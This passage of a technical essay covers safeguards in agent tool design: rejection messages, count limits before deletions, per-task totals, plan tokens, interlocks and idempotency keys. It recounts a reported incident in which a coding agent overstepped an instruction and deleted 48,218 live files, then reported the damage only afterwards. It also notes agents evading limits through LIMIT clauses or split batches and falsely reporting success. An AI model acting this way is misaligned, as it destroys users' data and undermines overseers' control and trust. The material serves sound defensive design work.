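Repair didn't break any correct calls, since it ran only after a call failed validation. In the main run on DICE-BENCH, 85 calls were wrong after the changes to the tools, and the validator could detect 63 of them. The other 22 passed validation, so they were never repaired. On BFCL, the validator could detect 73 of the 84 wrong calls. These proportions are probably higher than in ordinary use, because renaming an argument is the sort of change that makes a call invalid.

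On BFCL, the procedure ran on 32% of the tasks and increased the number of tokens by 47%. In a separate timed run, each repair call took 13 seconds on average.

Qi and colleagues studied a different kind of repair, in which developers retrain a model or adjust its internal activity so that it makes fewer wrong calls. They tested five existing methods on pairs of related requests that needed different tools. When a method corrected the model's choice for one request, it caused a new error on the other 37% to 50% of the time. An error message doesn't affect other tasks in this way, because it applies only to the call that failed.

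The researchers' own method, EscapeGuard, increases the model's attention to the current tool definitions when those definitions conflict with its habits. The researchers tested it on 400 requests after changing how the tools took their arguments, for example by splitting a date into three numbers or replacing Celsius with Fahrenheit.

| Calls to the right tool that contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
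|---|---|---|
| A missing argument or one of the wrong type or structure | 19.4% → 10.3% | 18.1% → 9.1% |
| A wrong value in a valid argument | 12.8% → 12.1% | 12.1% → 11.5% |

Errors of form fell by about half, while wrong values hardly changed. An ordinary validator could catch all the errors of form but almost none of the wrong values, because a temperature that the model failed to convert to Fahrenheit, for example, is still a number.

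### What a rejection message should contain

Suppose the refund tool receives a goodwill payment of 8,000 cents and the limit is 5,000. It could return this:

```json
{
  "executed": false,
  "errors": [
    {
      "field": "refund.amount_cents",
      "received": 8000,
      "rule": "must be from 1 to 5000"
    }
  ],
  "next_step": "Do not lower the amount just to pass this check. If the customer is owed more, use kind needs_review."
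}
```

The agent can see from the first line that no money has moved, so it can safely send a corrected call. If the tool can't determine whether the payment went through, it should instead report that the outcome is unknown and give the agent a way to find out.

The error then identifies the field, the value received and the rule it broke. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a validator that reports missing fields, wrong types, values outside an enum, and arguments it dropped. Listing all the errors in one message is better, because if a call contains three errors and the tool reports only the first each time, the agent needs three retries, and Claude may apologize to the user before completing them.

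Designers often leave out the last part, the next step. If a message gave only the limit, the model might write 5,000, and a customer owed $80 would get $50. If `reset_database` rejected "production" and just listed the permitted values, "staging" and "test", the model might pick one of them, with the same result as masking. The message should explain how to get the right value, or what to do if no permitted value is right.

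It is still uncertain how much detail an error message should give. Sigdel and Baral planned to compare a generic message, one that gave the location of the error and the expected type, and one that also gave the permitted values and a hint. They reported no results for that comparison. A designer can run a similar test by replaying rejected calls from the tool's log with different messages. The test should count how many second attempts do what the user asked, because a message that leads the model to write 5,000 would pass validation every time, even if the user asked for something else.

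The harness also needs a limit on retries. The validator in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* allows the model a fixed number of repair attempts, checks each repaired call before it runs, and logs any errors that remain after the last attempt. For a tool that moves money or deletes data, the harness should then hand the task to a person. If the same rejection appears in the log many times, the developer should change the schema or the tool's description.

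## Checking counts before destructive operations

A schema can limit a number that the model writes, such as the amount of a refund, but it can't limit how many records a filter will match. A request to delete every inactive customer looks the same whether there are 3 of them or 30,000, so the tool has to count the matching records before deleting them.

Shingo's fixed-value devices, such as the bin of exactly six bolts, check counts in factories. An agent's tool can do the same by comparing the number of items an operation is about to affect with a number set beforehand. This check suits destructive operations because some of the worst errors, such as a missing condition in a filter, change the number enormously.

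### Comparing the matches with an expected number

Suppose yesterday's import created 12 duplicate customer records, and a user asks the agent to delete them. The agent should filter by source and date, but it leaves out the date, so its filter matches all 40,000 customers the company has ever imported.

The tool can require the caller to state how many records it expects to delete:

```
delete_customers(filter, expected):
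    begin transaction
    ids = find and lock the customers that match filter
    if count(ids) != expected:
        roll back
        return "Nothing deleted. The filter does not match
                the expected number of customers."
    delete the customers in ids
    commit
    return ids
```

A transaction is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. Here the agent passes 12 as `expected`, the service finds 40,000 matches, and the transaction ends without deleting anything. This makes the check a control device, unlike the spring dish, which also worked by counting but could only warn.

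In the pseudocode, locking the records stops other programs from changing them between the count and the deletion. Deleting by identifier, without running the filter again, keeps records created in the meantime out of the batch. A simpler version deletes first, checks the row count the database reports, and rolls back if it is wrong. That works too, but it makes the database delete 40,000 records and then restore them.

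A rollback only undoes database changes, so if the operation deletes files or sends emails, the tool has to finish counting before it deletes or sends anything.

The tool also has to count the right things. If the database deletes a customer's orders along with the customer, a call that matches 12 customers might remove 3,000 orders. A safeguard in Entra, Microsoft's cloud directory service, has a similar gap. According to Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention*, for groups, the feature only prevents deletion of the group itself, so an error that removed every member of a large group would presumably not count.

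### Where the expected number comes from

The check can catch a faulty filter only if the expected count comes from another source. A careful agent might run a faulty filter as a query first, get 40,000 matches, and pass that number as the expected count. The service would then apply the same filter, find 40,000 matches, and delete them all.

| Source of the expected number | Number | What the tool does |
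|---|---|---|
| The agent's own filter, run first as a query | 40,000 | Deletes 40,000 customers |
| The user's request ("delete the 12 duplicates") | 12 | Rejects the call |
| The import's log, which recorded 12 duplicates | 12 | Rejects the call |

Running the query first still helps. The model may notice that 40,000 is far too many, and the check would still detect a change in the data between the query and the deletion. But if the filter is wrong, the count is now only a warning, because the model has to notice the error.

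The log is the best of these sources if the service can read it directly, because the model then doesn't supply the number. A number from the user's request still passes through the model, which could replace it and is most likely to do so after a rejection. If the error message reads "expected 12, matched 40,000", the model can copy 40,000 into its next call, much as it can add `confirm: true`. Leaving the number out of the message helps only a little, since the model can usually run the query itself. A better rule is to keep the first expected number for the whole task. The agent may correct the filter as often as the retry limit allows, but only a person can change the expected number.

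Sometimes the designer knows the expected count in advance. Many text-editing tools for agents, including Anthropic's, replace a passage only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. If the agent tries to replace `return None` and the file contains it five times, the tool makes no change and returns an error requesting more surrounding text. Because the expected count is built into the tool, the model can't supply a wrong one based on a bad search. When a programmer wants to change all five, the tool needs a separate option, and the check doesn't protect calls that use it.

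### Twelve wrong records instead of twelve right ones

A count can't detect a substitution. Suppose the agent filters by the wrong date, and that day's import also happened to create 12 records. The service finds 12 matches, as expected, and deletes 12 genuine customers. It would also accept 11 duplicates and one genuine customer. The bin of bolts has the same weakness, because it ends up empty even if all six bolts were the wrong length.

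An agent can also pass the check by capping the number of rows it deletes. In SQL, the usual language for database commands, adding `LIMIT 12` to a deletion makes it stop after 12 rows. An agent whose filter matched 40,000 customer records might add this to get the expected count. MySQL's *Replication and LIMIT* explains that the order of the affected rows is undefined unless the command specifies one, so the agent would delete an arbitrary 12 customers, probably none of them duplicates. A tool that checks counts should accept a filter but not a limit.

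If a record of the right items exists, the tool should compare the selected items with it. Checking against an import log that lists the 12 identifiers would reveal every substitution and make the count unnecessary. Counting is for the more common case where someone knows roughly how many items there should be but has no list.

### Ceilings and floors

Often nobody knows the exact number either. A user who asks an agent to delete all the spam accounts can't say how many there are. The tool can still enforce looser limits. For a company with 50,000 customers, they might look like this:

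| Limit | Rule | What it leaves uncaught |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | The call deletes 12 customers | The wrong 12 |
| Ceiling | The call deletes at most 100 | Any wrong deletion of up to 100 |
| Floor | At least 45,000 customers remain afterwards | Any wrong deletion that leaves 45,000 |
| Task total | All the calls in one task delete at most 100 | Wrong deletions within the allowance |

The MySQL database's `--safe-updates` option, also called `--i-am-a-dummy`, requires an update or deletion to identify its rows by a key (an indexed column), set a `LIMIT`, or do both. According to MySQL, the option is for people who forget the `WHERE` clause, which specifies the rows to change. Without that clause, a command normally changes every row in the table. The option mostly doesn't cap the number of rows a command can change, although people often describe it as a ceiling.

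This checks the form of the command, which makes it a contact device. It would stop an agent that wrote `DELETE FROM customers` with nothing after it. It would normally accept `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id > 0`, which names a key but still deletes every customer, and it would accept a `LIMIT` of a million.

The same option does limit reads, cutting query results off at 1,000 rows unless the query sets its own limit. An agent that listed the customers matching its filter and counted the list would therefore find 1,000 when there were 40,000. Asking the database for the count avoids this, because the result is a single row.

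The file-copying program rsync has a `--delete` option, which removes files from the destination that no longer exist at the source, and a `--max-delete=NUM` option, which limits how many it may remove. According to *rsync(1)*, rsync deletes files until it reaches the limit, skips the remaining deletions, and finishes with a warning and error code 25. So if a mistake marks 40,000 files for deletion and the limit is 100, the user still loses 100 files.

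Mare (2014), in *Feature Request*, objected to this on rsync's mailing list. In a script that runs on a schedule, the option lets the damage happen "a bit at a time", and even one run leaves the copy in an unknown state. Mare wanted rsync to refuse the whole job. Korb (2014), in *Feature Request*, suggested doing a dry run with the same limit and starting the real run only if error code 25 didn't appear. Mare had already considered this and found it impractical for copying 4 terabytes overnight. An agent's tool usually handles far less data, so counting first rarely takes as long, and I think the tool should by default refuse the whole operation if the count exceeds the limit.

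According to Microsoft's documentation, its tool for copying accounts from a company's own directory into Entra refuses by default to run any export with more than 500 deletions. It stops the whole export before deleting anything and emails an administrator. A limit suits the errors this check guards against because one small change can cause hundreds of deletions. For example, renaming an organizational unit (a folder of accounts) can put every account inside it out of scope.

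Designers should test what happens exactly at the limit. In 2004 an rsync user reported that `--max-delete=1` had deleted two files. Davison (2004), in *Strange behaviour with --max-delete option*, traced this to a `>` that should have been `>=`. Designers should also test a limit of 0, which older versions of rsync treated as no limit.

A floor depends instead on how much would remain after the operation. Amazon added one after an outage of S3, its storage service, on February 28, 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, a team member was following an established playbook to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing. One input to the command was wrong, so the tool removed more servers than intended. These servers supported the index subsystem, which records where every object in the region is stored, and the placement subsystem, which allocates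 storage for new objects. Both needed a full restart. The mistake happened at 9:37 a.m., and S3 wasn't operating normally until 1:54 p.m.

Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. The capacity check works even when the operator enters the wrong number, because it doesn't depend on how many servers they meant to remove. Suppose a subsystem has 100 servers and needs 70. The tool blocks a request to remove 50. If the operator enters 25 instead of 5, the removal goes through, but the subsystem still has enough servers to run. Slower removal gives people time to notice mistakes that the check allows.

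A floor is easy to set for servers because engineers can work out how many a service needs. Setting one for customer records is harder because a company doesn't need any particular number of them. The floor of 45,000 in the table would prevent a disaster, but an agent could still delete 5,000 records before reaching it.

### Four thousand calls that delete twelve records each

A limit on each call does not limit the number of calls. An agent that makes 4,000 calls, each removing the 12 records it expected to, deletes 48,000 records, even though every call passes the exact-count check and stays far below a ceiling of 100 records.

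Agents easily reach such totals because they work in loops. An agent might sort customers into batches of 12, wrongly classify them all as duplicates, and delete one batch after another. Or, if a limit of 100 blocks it from deleting 150 records, it might split the deletion into two calls of 75. Based on the error message alone, splitting the batch is a sensible response.

Microsoft's deletion limits apply to each run separately, so they can miss deletions spread over several runs. The provisioning service in Entra, which creates and removes accounts in other applications, checks its deletion threshold once per cycle. The scheduler for the directory export runs every 30 minutes, according to an older version of Microsoft's documentation. An error that produced 500 deletions in every run would remove 24,000 objects in a day without exceeding the default limit.

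A task total closes the gap by adding up the calls. The service keeps a running count for each task and tests it before each deletion:

```
    lock the task's running total
    if task.deleted + count(ids) > task.limit:
        roll back
        return "Nothing deleted. This task has reached its
                limit. Ask the user before continuing."
    delete the customers in ids
    task.deleted = task.deleted + count(ids)
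    commit
```

With a limit of 100, the loop that deletes 12 records per call stops after eight calls and 96 records, because a ninth would bring the total to 108. Updating the total in the same transaction as the deletion keeps the two consistent if either fails. Without the lock, ten parallel calls from an agent could each read a total of 0 and delete 100 records.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as one task. If the total is kept per session, an agent that starts a new session gets a new allowance. If an agent can create ten helpers and each gets its own allowance of 100, the limit for the job is effectively 1,000. The harness should therefore give each task an identifier that the model can't set or change, and pass it to every helper. A daily limit for the whole account adds a second safeguard that doesn't depend on how tasks are defined.

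A floor needs no such bookkeeping because it checks how many items would remain. It stops a long series of small deletions as reliably as one large deletion, but only after the small ones have brought the count down to the floor.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar reported in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) that the post had since disappeared. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and the known details come from news sites' retellings of the developer's account.

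The project was software for analyzing historical data on stock options. The developer wanted the agent to make and test repairs in a copy of the project, called the mirror. Internetua's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent not to change the original, and that the first ten repair tasks had gone well. The eleventh was to rebuild the mirror.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest description of what happened next. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332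 were in the mirror, and the developer attributed the other 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the folder that holds Git's history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The agent reported that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

Watching the agent would hardly have helped, because the script deleted about 470 live files a second. The right kind of limit on deletions might have helped. A limit of 500 would have blocked even the correct job, which was itself large. Suppose the limit had been 10,000.

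| Type of limit | Live files lost |
|---|---|
| None | 48,218 |
| Ceiling of 10,000 that stops partway, as rsync's does | Between 2,668 and 10,000 |
| Ceiling of 10,000 that counts first and refuses the whole job | 0 |
| Exact count of 7,332 from a record made with the mirror | 0 |
| Exact count taken from the script's own search | 48,218 |

The range in the second row depends on the order of deletion. If the script had deleted all 7,332 mirror files first, the remaining 2,668 deletions would have been in the live project. If it had followed the junctions first, all 10,000 deleted files could have been live ones.

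The last row shows the problem of the faulty filter again. A script that follows junctions when it deletes would also follow them when it counts, so its expected count would be 55,550 files. A separate check that counted correctly, without following junctions, would also fail, because it would find 7,332 files and approve a deletion that then removed 55,550. So the tool should count with the same code that deletes, and the expected number should come from somewhere else.

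A ceiling in a deletion tool wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't use such a tool. It wrote and ran a script, as the headline of *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* also states. The script would have contained a limit only if the agent had thought to write one. To apply regardless, the limit would have had to be in whatever controls access to the files. Antipov notes that Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can reach, but that it doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. A sandbox that kept the script inside the mirror would have prevented the loss without counting anything.

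The agent wrote its own script because the one it had been given couldn't do the job. A tool that could rebuild the mirror, with a count check built in, would at least have given it less reason to do so.

### Setting a limit and paying for false stops

A record of past operations is the best guide to setting a ceiling. Suppose a company's agent carried out 1,000 correct cleanup tasks last month: 950 deleted up to 20 customers each, 45 deleted between 21 and 200, and 5 deleted between 201 and 2,000. If reviewing and releasing a stopped task costs $5 of someone's time, the options are as follows.

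| Ceiling | Correct tasks stopped per month | Cost of reviews | Largest wrong deletion that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | $250 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | $25 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 0 | $0 | 2,000 |

Lowering the ceiling from 2,000 to 200 costs $25 a month and is clearly worth it if a wrong deletion of 1,000 customers is at all likely. Lowering it again to 20 costs another $225 a month, which is worth it only if wrong deletions of between 21 and 200 customers would otherwise cost more than that. A company might choose 200 if it can restore deleted customers in a few minutes, and 20 if it can't.

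A new tool has no past counts to base a limit on. Its developer can start with a low limit and raise it when it blocks correct tasks, or log the counts for a trial period before enforcing a limit, as with a new Kubernetes policy.

A suitable limit depends on the total number of records as well as the size of usual operations. A company with 400 employees could delete every account without reaching Entra's default threshold of 500 deletions, and Microsoft advises administrators to adjust the threshold to suit their organization. A rule that combines a number with a proportion, such as "at most 100 customers and at most 1% of all customers", keeps working as the company grows or shrinks.

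Requiring an exact count can also block a correct deletion. A colleague may already have deleted one of the 12 duplicates, or the user may have miscounted. Accepting any number up to 12 would avoid the first problem, and it seems reasonable when the user only wants the records gone. But too few matches can also mean the filter is wrong, so the tool should at least report the difference.

How disruptive a false stop is depends on who has to clear it. MySQL's safe-updates mode sometimes refuses a command even when it names a key. For example, it can refuse a command that compares a text column with the number 2222, because MySQL then can't use the column's index. The error message now includes the reason, so an agent can put quotation marks around the number and try again. Entra's stop has to be cleared by an administrator. According to the sample email, the export sent no objects, so one large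 batch of deletions may hold up unrelated changes.

People who meet too many false stops switch the check off. To let a large batch of deletions through, an administrator following Microsoft's procedure disables the threshold, runs the export, and turns the threshold back on. Microsoft warns against leaving it off and recommends a higher threshold where large batches are frequent. Even a brief gap is risky, because a deletion that joined the queue after the administrator's review would also go through. The provisioning service handles this better. It quarantines the job and lets the administrator approve the deletions that triggered the stop, so nobody has to remove the threshold. A tool for agents should likewise release the 150 deletions that someone has reviewed without raising the threshold for the next call.

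## Enforcing the order of steps

A motion-step device checks the order of steps, such as whether the agent looked at the records before deleting them, which a count check can't detect. Chase and Stewart describe one of Shingo's factory examples, in which shutters cover the key parts until the worker reaches into a bin that people often forget. The worker's hand breaks a light beam, and the shutters open. They call this an interlock because doing the easily forgotten step unlocks the next one. The beam only detects a hand, though, so a worker could reach into the bin, take nothing, and still open the shutters.

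Tools for agents can also have interlocks, using a version tag, a token or a log of earlier calls instead of a light beam.

### Reading before writing

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the address of customer 4127, and the tool for this replaces the whole record.

1. The agent reads the record, which includes the phone number 555-0100.
2. A colleague changes the phone number to 555-0199.
3. The agent writes the record back with the new address and the phone number from step 1.

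The address is now right, but the colleague's change is gone and nobody sees an error. Programmers call this a lost update.

HTTP, the protocol web services use, has a standard remedy. When the tool reads the record, the server returns a version tag (an ETag), such as "v7". The tool sends this tag back with the write, in a header called If-Match. By then the colleague's change has moved the record to "v8", so the server refuses the write with status code 412, "Precondition Failed". The agent has to read the record again before it can change the address.

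The `If-Match` header protects nothing if the tool leaves it out. A server can require the header by rejecting any write that lacks it with status code 428. It should also reject `If-Match: *`, which matches any existing version.

After a 412, a model could fetch the new tag and resend the same record. The server would accept it, and the colleague's phone number would still be lost. Letting the agent send only the field it is changing is safer, because the request then leaves out the phone number and can't overwrite it.

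Coding agents have the same problem with files that a person is also editing. finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes a version of Claude Code that refused to edit any file the model hadn't read. That version also compared the file's modification time with the time of the read. If the modification time was later but the model had read the whole file and the text was the same, the edit could still go ahead, because cloud backup and antivirus programs can update the modification time without changing the text.

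Anthropic's current documentation describes looser rules. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must still read a file before editing it. Newer models can edit an unread file if the Read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't require the user's permission. Claude can also edit a file that has changed since it was last read, if reading it wouldn't require permission and the passage to be replaced matches the current text exactly and unambiguously.

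A version tag covers the whole record, so any change to the record blocks the write. Matching a passage checks only that passage, which avoids false stops but misses some errors. For example, if a colleague renames the function `get_price` at the top of a file while the agent is adding a call to `get_price` further down, the agent's passage still matches, the edit succeeds, and the program breaks. Claude Code's result includes a warning that the file contains other changes, but it appears only after the edit.

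The looser rule seems riskier for the Write tool, which replaces a whole file and so has no old passage to match. Newer models can overwrite a file they have never read in that session, under the same conditions as for an edit. Every model must still first read Jupyter notebooks and any file it has seen only in part.

In many tasks, data could change between two calls. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks that needed at least two calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on data that an earlier call had read and that could change in between. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that judged pairs of tools by their descriptions found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences. Version tags don't depend on detecting these sequences, because the server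 compares the tags on every write.

### A plan and a token that fits only that plan

A version tag protects one record. For an operation on many records, a designer can split the tool into two calls, one that plans and one that applies the plan.

1. The agent calls `plan_deletion` with a filter.
2. The service finds the matching customers, stores their identifiers and version tags, and returns the list with a token such as `plan_9c2e`.
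3. The agent or a person compares the list with the user's request.
4. The agent calls `apply_deletion` with the token as its only argument.
5. The service checks the token and the version tags, deletes the customers in the stored plan, and marks the token as used.

The agent can no longer skip the dry run, and because `apply_deletion` accepts no filter, it can't preview one deletion and carry out another.

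Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers to match a written configuration, can also enforce the order of steps. The command `terraform plan -out=change.tfplan` saves a plan to a file, and `terraform apply change.tfplan` carries it out. If another operation has updated Terraform's record of what exists (its state) since the plan was made, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

When Terraform applies a saved plan, it doesn't compare the plan with the servers themselves. If someone resizes a server by hand in the cloud provider's console, Terraform's state stays the same, so the plan doesn't count as stale. Saved plans also don't expire, and Terraform applies them without asking for confirmation because it treats using the file as approval.

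The protection disappears if the agent doesn't use the saved plan file. An agent might show a person the output of `terraform plan`, get approval, and then run `terraform apply -auto-approve`. That command creates a new plan and executes it immediately, so it may make changes the person never saw. A harness can prevent this by allowing `terraform apply` only with a saved plan.

A weak token can undo the benefit of planning in several ways.

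| What the service fails to check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| That the token belongs to this exact plan | A person approves deleting 12 duplicates, and the agent uses the token to delete 12 other customers |
| That the token is recent | The agent applies Monday's plan on Friday, after the user has decided to keep the records |
| That nobody has used the token | The agent repeats an operation, such as a payment, that someone approved once |
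| That the records are unchanged | The agent deletes a duplicate that a colleague has since turned into a customer's main account |

Version tags can't replace an expiry time, because the user can change their mind without changing any record.

As with approvals in the Model Context Protocol, the service must prevent anyone from using a token twice. Some agent software can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint, which restores a used token but removes the record of its use from the agent's context. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with single-use approvals. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted it again in both attempts, whereas one that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. Two attempts is a tiny sample, but the result follows from the design, since a signature stays valid however often someone presents it.

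Even if the token is well made, a model that receives it can call `apply_deletion` straight after `plan_deletion`, before anyone has read the plan. When a person has to approve the deletion, the service should give the token to the harness, which can hold it until the person answers.

### Tools that unlock in sequence

Longer procedures need more than two steps in order. A designer can describe them with a state machine, which lists the states a task can be in and what moves it from one to the next. For refunds, it might look like this:

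| State | Tool that becomes available | What leads to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | `find_customer` | The service confirms who the customer is |
| Customer identified | `get_order` | The service finds an order that belongs to this customer |
| Order loaded | `propose_refund` | The customer accepts the proposal |
| Refund accepted | `submit_refund` | The payment goes through |

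The harness can hide `submit_refund` until the task reaches the last state, or it can show the tool from the start and reject early calls. Hiding the tool avoids wasted calls, but a model without a refund tool may tell the customer that refunds are impossible. When the harness rejects a call, it can return the name of the missing step. The state also has to record which customer and order are involved. If it recorded only "customer identified", an agent could identify one customer and then open another customer's order.

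*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a more general system in which developers write rules about the order of tool calls. One rule, paraphrased, allows `get_order_details` to run only if the agent has already called `find_user_id_by_email`, the call found a user, and that user owns the order.

Agent-C keeps a log of every call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the log provisionally and passes the log and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

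The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The table compares agents without and with it. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
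| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

Agent-C blocks any call that would break a rule, so its design guarantees the 100% scores. The completion rates are more informative. They rose for every model, and most for the weakest, so blocking calls didn't stop the agents from completing tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed more than half of the airline tasks while following every rule. Newer models would probably complete more tasks, but they could still book the wrong flight while making calls in the correct order.

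Agent-C increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds, and memory use by only about 3%. AgentSpec, an earlier rule system, took 409 seconds and completed slightly more of the airline tasks (38.7%), though agents using it broke the rules in about a fifth of them. The refund table above requires only a lookup before each call, so it should add almost no time. A solver is worth the extra time and memory when the rules are too complicated for such a table.

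Rules that require a later step are harder to enforce. If an agent must close any file it opens, no single call breaks the rule. Agent-C can only check at the end of the session whether the file is still open, and report an error if it is.

Some of the benchmark's policies require the customer's explicit confirmation. For these, the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the approval in the log. The tool isn't described as checking the customer's reply, so it presumably has the same weakness as `confirm: true`.

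### Retrying without acting twice

Sometimes the error is doing the right step twice. Suppose the agent calls `submit_refund` and the request times out, so it can't tell whether the refund went through. A careful agent looks for the refund before trying again, but this can still go wrong:

1. The agent sends the refund and the request times out.
2. It checks the customer's refunds and finds nothing.
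3. It sends the refund again, and this one goes through.
4. The original request, which was only slow, goes through as well.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can rule out a duplicate unless the agent knows the longest time a request can be delayed. Li also tested nine models on six simulated services. The six strongest models made a duplicate in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way.

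Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got the action done exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

An idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to every attempt at the same action, solves the problem without waiting. The service stores the key with the result of the first attempt and, if it receives the key again, returns that result instead of repeating the action. In Li's tests, letting every write accept a key lowered the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key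 for the retry.

This suggests that keys should be compulsory and that the model shouldn't manage them. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. When the prompt labeled the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the task unfinished in 19. With the label "Alternative key string", it chose correctly 39 times. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, made no mistakes under either label.

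Returning an agent to a checkpoint causes a similar error. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the agent made a bank transfer, returned to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and sent it again with a new reference number. The bank identified duplicates by reference number, so it paid twice in all ten trials.

Software can create the key instead, but it has to distinguish a retry from a new action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it with a hash function, which turns the same inputs into the same short code:

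`k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)`

If each time bucket lasts an hour, a request at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 get different keys, and the customer may receive two refunds. If the agent deliberately gives a customer two $5 credits, at 10:10 and 10:40, both credits get the same key and the second is never paid. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a framework that requires keys on all writes and computes them from arguments that the tool's designer chooses. By default, it returns the first result for any repeated key within 24 hours. If the designer chose only the customer and the amount, this framework would also drop the second credit.

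Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry. The harness could treat an identical call as a retry while the outcome of the first call is unknown, and as a new action once the service has reported success. The service should also reject a call that reuses a key with different arguments, as the billing service in Li's tests does. Otherwise, an agent that changed a refund from $5 to $8 would receive the result of the $5 refund and might report that it had paid $8.

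An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a key, because agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### Steps done without attention

All these devices can prove that a step happened, but not that the agent used what it learned. A version tag shows that someone fetched the record, but the model may still have ignored the phone number in it. A plan token shows that a plan exists, even if nobody read it. An idempotency key prevents a second refund, but not a first refund of the wrong amount.

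An agent can also follow the steps in order and still reach a false conclusion. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated about 30% of the writes that they could look up afterwards but that accepted no key. They relied on the lookup, even though it couldn't show a request still in transit. They duplicated only 13% of the writes with no lookup, because they usually asked a human operator for help.

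Chase and Stewart describe a partial remedy they call task substitution. A bank wanted its tellers to look at customers, so it required them to record each customer's eye color. Some callers to a cable company said their television was on channel 3 without checking, so the company began asking callers to switch to channel 5 and back to 3, which corrected the setting whether or not they had been paying attention.

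The cable company's method suits agents well. Before deleting data, a tool can require the backup's identifier and restore one record from it as a test. This is more reliable than asking the agent to confirm that a backup exists, because the agent can answer yes without looking.

The equivalent of the eye color question is a tool argument whose value appears only in the plan, such as the number of listed customers who have open orders. Validating this value would catch an agent that never received the plan or lost it from its context. But an agent can copy the number correctly without checking whether customers with open orders should be on the list.

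### Merging steps that always go together

When no model decision is needed between two steps, a designer can combine them in one call. OpenAI's guide recommends this for functions that always run in sequence. In its example, `mark_location()` always follows `query_location()`, so the developer can move the marking into the query function. The model then can't skip the marking or do it first, so the tool needs no interlock.

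Merging also leaves less time for the data to change. When Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of calls in a simulated Slack workspace, the average gap between the two steps fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. The data could still change during that gap, so the merged call should also lock the record or compare version tags.

The disadvantage is that the model no longer sees the result of one step before the next one runs.

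| Steps | Merge them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund and email the receipt | Yes | The receipt always follows |
| Find a customer's latest order and get its delivery status | Yes | Code can pick the latest order |
| Search for Maria Lopez and close the account | No | There may be several customers with that name |
| Plan a deletion and apply it | No | Someone should compare the plan with the request |

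A merged call can fail halfway. If it issues the refund but fails to email the receipt, the tool should report both outcomes, and a retry with the same idempotency key should send only the receipt. Separate calls make a partial failure easier to see because each returns its own result.

Some pairs of steps only occasionally need a decision between them. A tool could search for Maria Lopez and close her account in one call if it finds exactly one match, and otherwise change nothing and return the list of matches. This saves a call, but a single match can be the wrong Maria Lopez if the right one is registered under another name. Closing an account is hard to reverse, so the extra call is probably worth keeping.

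## Using warnings where rejection is not possible

An interlock needs a rule the designer can state in advance, such as "no deletion without a plan". If nobody can write such a rule, as with tactless emails or unwise discounts, a tool can only warn.

### Four conditions for a warning to work

Suppose a user asks an agent to invite customers to an event, and the group that the agent picks includes 600 people who have closed their accounts. The `email_customers` tool can't reject every such group, because some messages, such as a final refund notice, should go to former customers. For a warning to prevent the wrong emails, four things have to happen:

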